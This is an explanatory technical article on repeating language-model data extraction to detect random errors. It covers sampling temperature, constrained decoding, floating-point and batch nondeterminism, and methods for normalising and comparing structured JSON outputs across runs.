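# Running a language model's data extraction several times to find random errors

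## Extraction, repeated runs and the two kinds of error

Data extraction means finding particular facts in a document and writing them in a form that a program can use. Companies extract totals and due dates from invoices, hospitals extract measurements from scan reports, and legal researchers extract the circumstances of an offence from court judgments. For a long time, people did this by hand or wrote rules for a program to follow. Large language models, which produce text by predicting how a given text continues, can now do it from a plain instruction.

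A language model given the same document and instruction twice may return different totals. The University of Maryland's *Correct and consistent extraction*, a course page for students, suggests running the extraction several times, comparing the results, and using an answer only if a high percentage of the attempts produce an equivalent one. A run is one complete execution of the extraction, with the same model, prompt, document and settings each time. Repetition can expose wrong values that change from run to run, but not those that come back every time.

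### From document to record

Take a British invoice. The supplier is Acme Ltd, the invoice number is INV-2071, the total is £1,250.00, and the due date appears as 03/04/2026, which in British order means 3 April. A company that wants these facts in its accounts system needs a structured output, meaning an answer in a fixed form that a program can read. The usual form is JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs. A correct record would look like this:

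```
{"invoice_number": "INV-2071", "vendor": "Acme Ltd",
 "total": 1250.00, "due_date": "2026-04-03"}
```

Each named slot is a field. The company describes the record it wants in a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. In this example, the fields hold two strings, a number, and a date written year first. Most developers write schemas in JSON Schema, a language that can also limit a list's length or set the pattern a string must match, as Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain in *JSONSchemaBench*. Their paper presents a test collection of about 10,000 schemas from real software.

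### How a model writes a value

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words or numbers. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. The setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the draw. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

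*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the model has written the first digit of an invoice total. At temperature 1, it gives the correct continuation, 250, a probability of 0.8 and 520, which swaps two digits, a probability of 0.2. The odds are 4 to 1 in favor of 250. Changing the temperature to *T* raises these odds to the power 1/*T*. At temperature 0.5 they become 16 to 1, and about 6% of runs contain the swapped digits. At temperature 2 they fall to 2 to 1, and a third of runs contain the error. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

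A low temperature therefore makes output more repeatable, but more accurate only when the most likely value is correct. If the probability of the wrong total, 520, had been 0.8, the same change in temperature from 1 to 0.5 would have raised the share of wrong totals from 80% to 94%. The chance of all five runs giving the wrong total would have risen from about a third to about three quarters.

Users can't change the temperature on several current models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and later models fail if they set the temperature to anything but its default. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many providers' models, reports on its *gpt 6 astra* page that OpenAI also rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that set a temperature. Anthropic notes that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models, since small numerical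 differences in the computation can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

### What constrained decoding guarantees

A model that can draw on its whole vocabulary can also produce a record that no program can read, with a missing bracket or an invented field name. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media, had this problem when it used Google's Gemini to divide news broadcasts into stories. *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* reports that with some prompts as many as half of the JSON records were invalid. After the project switched to a mode that enforces a schema, the output was nearly flawless.

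Such modes use constrained decoding, which Geng and colleagues describe as a loop. Before each draw, the software works out from the schema and the text so far which tokens could still lead to a valid record. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, draws one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats until the model produces the end token. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a schema with a single number field called "value", where an opening brace is valid as the first token but not after the model has written the brace and the letters "val". In OpenAI's own tests, training a model on complicated schemas brought it to 93% valid records, and adding the constraint brought it to 100%. A record can still be invalid if the model refuses to answer on safety grounds or a length limit cuts the text off.

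All of this concerns only the output's form. The software compares each token with the schema and never with the document, so it accepts 1250.00 or 1520.00 regardless of which one the document contains. *OmniStruct* (2025), a benchmark for turning text into structured data, describes the guarantee as holding even where the model has not fully understood the format instruction. Google's *Structured outputs* guide tells developers to prepare for results that are "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect", and *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a paper on small models, calls the same case "wrong answer, valid schema".

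A schema can even force the model to produce a wrong value. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide requires every field in a schema to be mandatory, so a developer must permit the value null to allow for a missing due date. Otherwise, the model must write a date even if the invoice contains none. Permitting null may not be enough, since models extracting data generally tend to supply an answer rather than indicate that they don't have one, according to the University of Maryland page.

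Wrong values inside well-formed records are common. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025), of the error-detection company Cleanlab, built four new tests because they had found so many mistakes in the answer keys of existing ones. On insurance claims, GPT-5 filled in 76.7% of fields correctly, but only 30% of its records were right in every field. On personal information, the figures were 97.9% and 46%. Even a rare error has many chances to occur in a record with dozens of fields, so scoring whole records is too coarse to show where a model goes wrong.

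### Each field as a distribution

The better unit is one field of one document. A run makes many draws to produce the field's value, including those behind any reasoning the model writes before the record, but only the final value matters for checking. If the company could extract its invoice a million times, the values for the total would settle into stable proportions, perhaps 80% for 1250.00 and 20% for 1520.00. Those proportions are the field's distribution, which gives the probability *P*(*v*) that a run returns each possible value *v*. Each run draws one value from this distribution, and repeated runs estimate it because the share of runs that return *v* approaches *P*(*v*) as the number of runs grows.

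The estimate is rough when there are few runs. If each run independently has a 0.2 probability of producing the wrong total, that total will appear in none of five runs about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and in exactly one about 41% of the time.

Fields need separate distributions because they differ in difficulty. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of extraction from ultrasound reports on endometriosis, measured accuracy of 97.3% on dates and 92.7% on numbers for the open-weight model gpt-oss:20b, with more of the errors in free text and categories. The same field also varies in difficulty between documents, since one invoice may be a clean file and the next a bad scan. Changing the model, prompt, schema or temperature may change the distribution. Even the schema can affect accuracy. Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding improved accuracy on their tasks by up to 4%, while *The Constraint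 Tax* argues that in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters a rigid format can displace the reasoning that leads to the right answer.

Treating each field by itself is a simplification, because fields in the same run are not independent. The model writes them in the order in which the schema lists them, as OpenAI notes, and each new token depends on the text before it, so a misread subtotal can lead to a wrong total. The simplification does no harm when comparing runs on a single field, but multiplying field accuracies to predict how many whole records are correct would give a misleading result.

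A random error is a wrong value that appears in some runs but not others. A repeated error is the same wrong value in every run, which happens when the model assigns nearly all of the field's probability to that value. Surface variation is a difference in wording or format that leaves the meaning unchanged, as when the probability is split between two spellings of one company name.

Random errors can be common. If the wrong total had a probability of 0.8, most runs would return it, but it would still be a random error as long as some run returned something else.

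Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Too Consistent to Detect*, a study of trivia and science questions with free-text answers. They took each model's greedy answer and, where it was wrong, sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly.

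The definitions of repeated and random errors have to include the number of runs. A wrong value with a probability of 0.95 will appear in all five runs 77% of the time, but in all fifteen runs only 46% of the time. So an error that looks repeated after five runs may turn out to be random after fifteen, even though the underlying distribution hasn't changed.

### Five runs over one invoice

Here is what five runs over the Acme invoice might return, with commas added to the totals for legibility.

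| Field | Correct value | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | INV-2071 | INV-2071 | INV-2071 | INV-2071 | INV-2071 | INV-2071 |
| Vendor | Acme Ltd | Acme Ltd | ACME Limited | Acme Ltd | Acme Ltd | ACME Limited |
| Total (£) | 1,250.00 | 1,250.00 | 1,250.00 | 1,250.00 | 1,520.00 | 1,250.00 |
| Due date | 2026-04-03 | 2026-03-04 | 2026-03-04 | 2026-03-04 | 2026-03-04 | 2026-03-04 |

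All five records satisfy the schema. The vendor strings differ only in form, so a program that compares them character by character will report a disagreement where there is no error. Run 4 contains a random error in the total. The due date contains a repeated error. In every run, the model reads 03/04 in the American order, with the month first.

The company cannot see this because it does not know the correct values, which is why it is extracting them. From the five runs alone, the due date looks as trustworthy as the invoice number.

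Gun (2026) gives the algebra behind this in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, a study of loan conditions in American companies' annual reports. He writes each extracted amount as the sum of the true value, an error common to all the systems being compared, and an error specific to one system. Subtracting one output from another cancels the true value and the common error, leaving only the difference between the specific errors. For the invoice total, run 4 minus run 1 is 270, which is run 4's entire specific error. For the due date, every run has a common error of minus 30 days and no specific error, so the difference between any two runs is zero.

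Gun used four different models, so a misreading peculiar to one of them counted as specific error and could show up as disagreement. With five runs of a single model, that model's consistent misreadings count as common error instead. Gun compares agreeing models to witnesses, who are persuasive if each saw the event independently and much less so if they all watched through the same window. Runs of one model are even less independent than different models, because they also share that model's own misreadings.

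### What follows from disagreement and from agreement

If a field has one right answer and two runs return values that differ in meaning, at least one run must be wrong. The company cannot tell from the disagreement alone which one it is, and both may be wrong. Agreement does not prove that a value is right, because a model that misreads the field the same way every time can return five identical values, just as a reliable model does. Agreement can still be good evidence if repeated errors are rare enough compared with values that are consistently right, but the company would have to measure how rare they are.

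Errors that repeat across runs do occur with real documents. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra twice at temperature 1 on descriptions of offences in Slovak judgments. They compared the two runs with each other and with reference answers that law students had prepared, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In 200 cases of driving despite a ban, the two runs agreed perfectly on the date the decision took effect (kappa 1.000). Against the reference answers, the kappa was 0.919. So wherever the model's date differed from the reference, both runs gave the same date. Some of these differences may be errors in the reference, but comparing the runs could not have revealed any of them.

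In their 200 cases of driving under the influence, the gap was often wider. For the driver's licence status, kappa was 0.90 between runs and 0.51 against the reference. For the substance the driver had taken, the figures were almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.84.

The condition that the field has one right answer also matters in practice. Knap and colleagues asked for the reason the police had stopped the driver, and kappa was 0.67 between runs but only 0.12 against the reference. Their human annotators also disagreed about whether erratic driving pointed to suspected intoxication or to a traffic violation. When two runs disagree on such a case, neither has necessarily misread the judgment, because the instructions didn't define the right answer. The researchers propose a more explicit rule for the category.

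## Why identical runs give different results

Two runs with the same document, prompt and settings can differ because, at any temperature above 0, the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. This variation is deliberate, and it shows how the model spreads its probability over the possible values of a field. At temperature 0 the model doesn't pick at random, but outputs still vary because the computed probabilities shift slightly with conditions on the server. That variation mostly shows whether two tokens were almost tied.

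### Random draws and seeds

Software makes its random draws with a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. To choose a token, the software can take the next number in the sequence, between 0 and 1, and compare it with the token probabilities. If the token 250 has probability 0.8 and the token 520 has probability 0.2, any number below 0.8 gives 250 and any other number gives 520.

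A fixed seed repeats the random numbers, but the model's probabilities can still change between runs. Suppose the model gives 250 a probability of 0.8 and the seed produces 0.7995, which selects 250. If a small numerical difference lowers that probability to 0.799, the same seed selects 520. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that a change in the order of computation can also change the sequence of random numbers.

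Providers make only limited promises about repeatability. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists the seed setting as deprecated and offers only a "best effort" at repeatable sampling. It refers developers to a system fingerprint in the response for detecting changes to the system behind the model. According to Cohere's *predictable outputs* page, the same seed gives the same tokens in consecutive requests, but updates to the model may invalidate the seed.

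Runs meant to find random errors need different seeds, or no fixed seed. Five runs with the same seed are close to five copies of one run, so their agreement is almost no evidence that the extracted data are free of random errors.

### From a rounding difference to a different record

The variation at temperature 0 starts with how computers store numbers. Floating-point numbers have a limited number of significant digits, so most additions involve rounding, and the total can depend on the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds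 back down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He shuffled and added the same eight numbers 10,000 times. Their true total is zero, but he got 102 different totals. A model computes the score of every token from a great many sums, most of them with far more than eight numbers.

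Rounding makes runs differ only if the order of addition changes. Some operations on a graphics processor (GPU) add numbers in whatever order its many cores finish, but the operations a model needs to generate text generally don't. Yuan and colleagues give the common explanation that runs differ because of this finishing order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their passage and disagrees. When Horace He of the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

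His explanation is that the batch size varies. A server handles requests from many users together, because a GPU is most efficient with a lot of work to do at once, and the number of requests in the batch rises and falls with traffic. The kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, adapt to that number. With a large batch, each core can add up one request's sum from start to finish. With a small batch, there are more cores than requests, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds the partial totals at the end. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added. Most kernels in use are not batch-invariant, which means that the result for one request can depend on how many others are in the batch.

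The data extracted from a company's invoice can therefore vary with the requests other users send to the same server at the same time. An identical set of requests from all users would give identical outputs, but no single user can arrange that. The server may also process a long document in several pieces, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text, and either can change the order of addition. Reuse could affect repeated extraction in particular, because the second run sends the same document as the first.

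These differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues give the probabilities at the point where two answers to the same question diverged. In one answer, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the other, rounding had erased that lead of almost six percentage points, and the model chose "have" by 46.65% to 46.64%. An effect of this size would not change the invoice total, where the split was 80% to 20%.

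After a flip, the rest of the outputs can differ. A flip in the reasoning that a model writes before the record can change a field even if that field's value was never close to a tie. For example, the model may take the total from another part of the invoice and give that number just as high a probability.

### How much the output changes

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0 and with 1,000 tokens of output each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 outputs were identical, which is strong evidence for He's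 explanation.

Both birthplaces are correct, so the texts first differed only in wording, and a count of distinct texts doesn't show how many of them differed in a fact. The Acme record is also only a few dozen tokens long, and these texts began to diverge well after that point. A short extraction with no reasoning before it should vary less than an essay does. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work by Atil and colleagues that found consistency falls as outputs get longer.

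Yuan and colleagues ran four small models under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, more than 90% of answers on the MATH500 mathematics test diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. BF16 has 7 bits for a number's digits and FP32 has 23, so rounding differences are far smaller in FP32. Token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones.

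Scores varied much less than texts. On MATH500, the standard deviation of that model's accuracy across the 12 configurations was about 1 percentage point in BF16. It was 9 points on AIME'24, but that test has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. For the two models that don't write long reasoning, the standard deviation was under 2 points on both tests. Answers can still vary when the score is stable, because different configurations can get different problems right.

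The same caution applies to the closest evidence from document work. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) had models replace names, dates and other identifying details in children's cancer notes with placeholders. They ran the models through Amazon's Bedrock service, which had no seed setting, and set the temperature to 0 where they could. They list three causes of variation: the order of floating-point operations, the routing of requests to different hardware, and the length of the outputs, where one different token early on changes everything after it in 20,000 characters or more of text.

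They then ran their three best configurations five times each on ten notes containing 1,758 identifying details. They scored each run with F1, which combines the share of details the model found with the share of its replacements that were right.

| Configuration | Standard deviation of F1 over five trials |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one pass | 0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a second pass in a structured format | 0.005 |
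| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Claude Opus 4.8 checking its replacements | 0.018 |

With Opus as the checker, F1 ranged from 0.890 to 0.942, and the number of wrong replacements from 116 to 327. Random sampling probably caused some of this variation, although Palacios and colleagues attribute all the variation in their trials to the infrastructure. They note that Opus 4.8 rejects the temperature setting, so they could not make it decode greedily. Anthropic's *Method* page for its Ruby library gives the default temperature as 1.0. If Opus 4.8 ran at that default, its trials included random sampling as well as any numerical noise.

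Numerical noise can still grow when one call builds on another. In a separate test on all 100 of their notes, Palacios and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite its own output in a second pass. Two of three runs made between 500 and 700 wrong replacements, and the third made 1,524. Sonnet ran at a temperature of 0, so random sampling can't explain that jump. Much of it came from the second pass reformatting the text, which the scoring counted as errors. Restricting the second pass to JSON removed the problem.

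### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Developers can no longer choose between temperature 0 and a higher setting for many current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, as well as top_p and top_k, which restrict the draw to the likelier tokens. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5, version 1.0 of the company's Python library doesn't define any of the three settings. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, states that the temperature of its model kimi-k2.6 can't be modified. The restriction goes back at least to OpenAI's GPT-5 generation. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that only the default value of 1 is allowed.

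For models that still accept a temperature setting, Cohere says on its *Temperature* page that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". This is hard to reconcile with the Thinking Machines and Yuan experiments unless Cohere runs its models on batch-invariant kernels, which the page doesn't mention.

Software that sits between the developer and the model may ignore the temperature setting without returning an error. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, does this with a temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5. *honor temperature 0 on claude for deterministic output* describes a bug in Agno, a framework for building AI agents, that treated a temperature of 0 as no temperature at all, so Claude ran at its default near 1.0. A developer would then believe they were measuring numerical noise when the model was sampling at its default temperature. A quick check is to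 ask the model for a random word twenty times. At temperature 0, nearly all the words should be the same.

Reasoning makes these models' output more random. Claude Fable 5.2 can always think before it answers, and it controls how much, so two runs can generate very different amounts of text before reaching the same field.

### What repeated runs sample

The Feynman experiment shows why agreement between runs at temperature 0 measures something different from agreement at a higher temperature. Rounding could reverse the order of "Queens" and "New York City" only if the model gave them nearly equal probabilities. At temperature 1, the two continuations would therefore have appeared about equally often, and two runs that each gave one of them would have matched about half the time. At temperature 0, with a split of 992 to 8, two runs match 98% of the time (0.992² + 0.008²), even though the model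 and its probabilities are the same. The 98% reflects how often the batch happened to change which continuation ranked first, and it could have been quite different on a busier or quieter server.

When one way of starting the reasoning is clearly the most likely, runs at temperature 0 can all repeat an error that runs at temperature 1 would probably reveal. Suppose the Acme invoice contains a subtotal, a delivery charge and a total, and the model can begin its reasoning in three ways. One has a probability of 0.4 and leads to the wrong total, 1,520.00. The other two have a probability of 0.3 each, and both lead to the correct total, 1,250.00. At temperature 1, 60% of runs return the correct total, and five runs have a 91% chance of containing at least one disagreement. At temperature 0, the model picks the most likely opening, and rounding will seldom overturn a lead of ten percentage points,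 so all five runs will usually return 1,520.00.

In this example, the wrong total is a random error at temperature 1 and a repeated error at temperature 0. Greedy decoding picks the less likely value because it compares tokens one step at a time and doesn't add up the probabilities of the different outputs that give the same value. Runs at temperature 0 generate the same text, except occasionally when two tokens are almost equally likely, while runs at a positive temperature sample from the distribution of possible values for the field.

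At temperature 0, disagreement in meaning is still worth acting on, but agreement is only weak evidence that a field is free of random error. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature. A company that moves from an older model at temperature 0 to Claude Fable 5.2 may well see more fields disagree, even if the new model is more accurate, because its runs now sample from a distribution of outputs that the old setting hid.

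Numerical noise also occurs at positive temperatures, but there it only slightly changes the probabilities. Yuan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and compared average accuracy between configurations. On MATH500, the averages varied more in BF16 than in FP32 for all four models, though never by much more than half a percentage point. On AIME'24 the pattern sometimes reversed, which they attribute to the small number of problems. For someone checking a field with five runs, random sampling affects the results far more than rounding does.

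Changes made by the provider are harder to ignore, because they alter the distribution the outputs are drawn from. Palacios and colleagues warn that a model on Bedrock can change while its name stays the same, so runs made minutes apart are safer to compare than runs made months apart.

### Making inference deterministic

Thinking Machines Lab's kernels remove rounding differences between runs by adding numbers in the same order for every batch size, but they are slower. Matrix multiplication alone became about 20% slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with a version that improved one kernel. Little effort had gone into optimizing the kernels, so these figures probably overstate the lasting slowdown.

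Identical results also require identical hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes the lab's kernels as dependent on the type of GPU, and proposes a system, ReproFuse, that gives the same bits on different types. It combines batch-invariant kernels with arithmetic restricted to operations whose rounding follows a common standard. Yuan and colleagues instead reduce the rounding. Running a model entirely in FP32 roughly doubles memory and time compared with BF16, so their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of examples still diverged with it. Organisations that run their own models can use any of these methods, but customers of a hosted service have to accept the provider's kernels.

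When an extraction is reproducible, an auditor can rerun it and get the record that the company acted on. A developer who changes the prompt and sees a field change also knows that the prompt caused it.

Making the system deterministic does not make the field more accurate. On the invoice with three openings, a deterministic system returns 1,520.00 on every run, so the company no longer sees the rare different result that might have drawn attention to the field. The value is still just as uncertain, because a slightly different scan of the same invoice or a reworded instruction could move the model to another opening and produce 1,250.00. Determinism guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input, and the company's next invoice will be different.

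The two aims are compatible if the company controls the software. If it uses batch-invariant kernels, a positive temperature and a different recorded seed for each run, the five runs sample the field's distribution and anyone can reproduce them later on the same hardware. For testing models, Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend several runs at a non-zero temperature where resources allow, and FP32 where only one greedy run is possible.

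## Deciding whether two structured outputs agree

Once a company has five records of the same invoice, it needs a rule for deciding which values count as the same, and the rule affects how many disagreements it finds. In *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports* (2026), Versteeg, De Bruin and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus extract 14 fields from 50 reports in which a British agency assessed medicines. Some reports covered several medicines or illnesses, so there were 60 records and 840 values. On a second run, 19 values (2.26%) were different, but five of these differed only in word order or punctuation, and 14 (1.67%) differed in meaning. Comparing the text character by character would have overstated the disagreement in meaning by more than a third.

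If the rule for comparing outputs is too strict, superficial differences count as disagreement, and the company discards or rechecks correct values. Random errors go unnoticed if the rule is so loose that it treats different values as the same. Versteeg and colleagues applied a loose rule in one part of their accuracy scoring. The model sometimes put restrictions on a medicine's use in the field for the illness it treats, and they counted 13 such values as correct because the right information was there. A human reader may accept that, but a program that looks only in the restrictions field would miss the information.

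No rule for comparing the two runs could have caught errors that the model made in both. Its verdicts on whether a medicine worked better than the alternatives were right 73% of the time, which means about 16 of 60 were wrong. Only one verdict changed on the second run, so nearly all of those errors were repeated.

### Parsing and normalising

The program first parses each output, turning the JSON text into a data structure. This removes differences in spacing and field order, and makes 1250.0 and 1250.00 the same number. An output that doesn't parse has no values to compare. *Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives such an output a score of zero, which suits a test of how well models write structured formats. A company looking for misread values should count failed runs separately, because a missing bracket doesn't show whether the model misread the invoice total.

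The next step is to normalise the values. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 370 business documents, converts dates to the year-first format and collapses repeated spaces. It then requires values to be exactly equal, with few exceptions.

Normalisation can introduce errors. Suppose one run returns Acme's due date as printed, 03/04/2026, and another returns 2026-04-03. Both correctly mean 3 April, but a converter set to American order turns the first into 2026-03-04 and creates a disagreement. If a third run has misread the date as 2026-03-04, the converter also makes a correct value match a wrong one. Requiring a single date format in the schema avoids this, but the model then has to convert the date and may get it wrong.

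Numbers can also be ambiguous, since 1.250 means 1,250 in German notation and 1.25 in English. Units can differ too. If a scan report gives a length as 2.5 cm, one run may return 2.5 cm and another 25 mm. The program has to convert both to the same unit before it drops the unit, or it will compare 2.5 with 25. For company names, ignoring case and keeping a short list of equivalents, such as Ltd for Limited, is enough to match "Acme Ltd" with "ACME Limited". Ignoring case is less safe for product codes, where a capital letter may distinguish two products.

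A model can also write category labels that aren't permitted. In *LLM StructCore* (2026), a paper on filling in records with 134 items, a model wrote "present" where the permitted label was "y", and "yes" where it was "certainly chronic". A lookup table can safely turn "present" into "y". But if the permitted labels also include one for possibly chronic, mapping "yes" to either label would be a guess. Constrained decoding prevents these errors if the schema lists the permitted labels.

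### A rule for each type of field

Even after normalisation, one rule won't suit every field. In *ExtractBench* (unrelated to Zhang's benchmark of the same name), Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) specify a comparison rule for each field in the schema. They designed the rules for comparing an output with a reference answer, but most work equally well for comparing two runs.

| Type of field | Rule |
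|---|---|
| Identifiers and codes | Identical text |
| Status labels | Identical text, ignoring case |
| Text that may contain typing errors | Edit-distance similarity of at least 0.8 |
| Counts | Same number |
| Amounts | Within 0.1% |
| Free text | A second model judges whether the meaning is the same |

The edit distance between two strings, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity. INV-2071 and INV-2077 differ in one character out of eight, so their similarity is 0.875 and they pass the 0.8 threshold. "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Limited" need four insertions, which gives 0.67, so they fail. On this invoice, the rule would reject a correct company name and accept a wrong invoice number, so it is unsuitable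 for identifiers.

A 0.1% tolerance for amounts has a similar weakness. It allows a difference of £1.25 on Acme's total, so 1,250.00 and 1,251.00 match, and £5,000 on a £5 million loan. A tolerance makes sense when a document gives the same amount as both £12.35 million and £12,345,678, since either is a fair answer. When the model only has to copy a number from the page, there is no reason to accept any difference.

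Tolerance also causes trouble when there are more than two runs. If three runs return 100.00, 100.08 and 100.16, the second value matches both of the others, but the first and third don't match each other, so it is unclear how many runs agree. A benchmark avoids this by comparing every value with one reference answer, which the company doesn't have.

Free text is harder to compare because two correct answers may share few words. One method converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then accepts a pair if the similarity of their embeddings is above some threshold. But texts about the same subject tend to have similar embeddings even when they contradict each other. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, tested an embedding-based measure called BERTScore on JSON records whose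 values they had altered. The average score was 0.960 when the alterations were paraphrases and 0.958 when they changed the meaning, so no threshold could have separated the two reliably. These scores were for whole records, in which unchanged text raises the score. Comparing one field at a time should work better, but it is still worth testing a threshold on real pairs before relying on it.

The other method is to ask a second model whether two values mean the same thing. Ferguson and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash for this, and a developer can add instructions, such as treating "Inc" and "Incorporated" as equivalent. A judging model can handle synonyms that no list contains, but it is slower than a fixed rule and, as Zhao and colleagues point out, its answers can vary from run to run.

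### Missing values

A run can leave a field without a value by writing null, writing an empty string, or omitting the field's name (the key) from the record. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish an absent key from an explicit null. They count an omission when the reference has a value and the key is absent, and a hallucination when the reference is null and the model supplies a value. Zhang and colleagues treat an absent key as null.

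Zhang's rule is usually better for comparing runs. Null and an absent key both mean that the run found no due date, and an empty string nearly always means the same. Software may not treat them as equal unless configured to. By default, mokhld's *json-semantic-diff*, a free library for comparing JSON, treats null and an absent key as different, and does the same with the text "42" and the number 42.

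A missing value disagrees with a present one. If one run returns a due date and four return null, either that run invented the date or the other four missed it. A program that drops nulls before comparing would be left with one date and report agreement.

Converting words such as "none" to null before comparing outputs can hide a real difference. In a field for allergies, "none" may mean that the patient has no allergies, while null means that the document doesn't mention them, and the difference matters to a doctor.

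### From fields to records and lists

The simplest way to combine the field comparisons is to count two records as agreeing only if every field agrees. The five Acme runs make ten pairs of records. With exact text comparison, only two pairs agree, because the company name varies. After normalising the name, six pairs agree, and the other four all involve run 4, which has the wrong total. Keeping the result for each field is more useful than keeping a single result for the record, because it shows that the total needs checking. Statistics that summarise agreement over many runs start from these field results.

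Lists need an extra step, because the program has to match the items in one run with those in another. For example, the Acme invoice might have five lines, and run B might leave out the toner.

| Position | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper, 40.00 | Paper, 40.00 |
| 2 | Toner, 310.00 | Desk, 450.00 |
| 3 | Desk, 450.00 | Chair, 300.00 |
| 4 | Chair, 300.00 | Delivery, 150.00 |
| 5 | Delivery, 150.00 | (nothing) |

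Comparing by position finds one match and four disagreements, even though the runs differ in only one item. Omissions like this are common when models extract data from long documents. Zhang and colleagues found that general-purpose models often cut long lists short, and the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages to 27.9% on those of more than 50.

Aligning the items first solves this problem. The program scores every possible pair of items by how much they differ, for example by the number of fields that don't match, and looks for the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total score. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every combination. Here it matches the paper, desk, chair and delivery with their counterparts, for a total score of zero, and leaves the toner unmatched.

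Two common scores then measure the overlap. If run A has *a* items, run B has *b* items and *m* of them match, then

Jaccard = *m* / (*a* + *b* − *m*)  and  F1 = 2*m* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 5, *b* = 4 and *m* = 4, the Jaccard score is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89. Both scores stay the same if the runs are swapped, which matters because neither run is the reference.

If run B also returns the chair's price as 330.00, only three items match completely, and the Jaccard score falls to 0.5. The alignment still pairs the two chair entries because their descriptions match, so the program can report that the toner is missing and the chair's price differs. Seven individual values match, out of ten in run A and eight in run B, which gives an F1 of 0.78.

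A Jaccard score without alignment is enough when items are simple and either match completely or don't match. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used it to check a system that extracts lists of claims from models' written reasoning about logic puzzles. They ran the extraction three times on the same texts and removed duplicate claims. Overlap between runs averaged 0.79 to 0.98, depending on which model had written the reasoning. Removing duplicates would be risky on an invoice, where two identical chairs may be listed on separate lines. If one run lists the chair twice and another lists it once, removing duplicates hides the £300 difference. One-to-one alignment reveals it by leaving the second chair unmatched.

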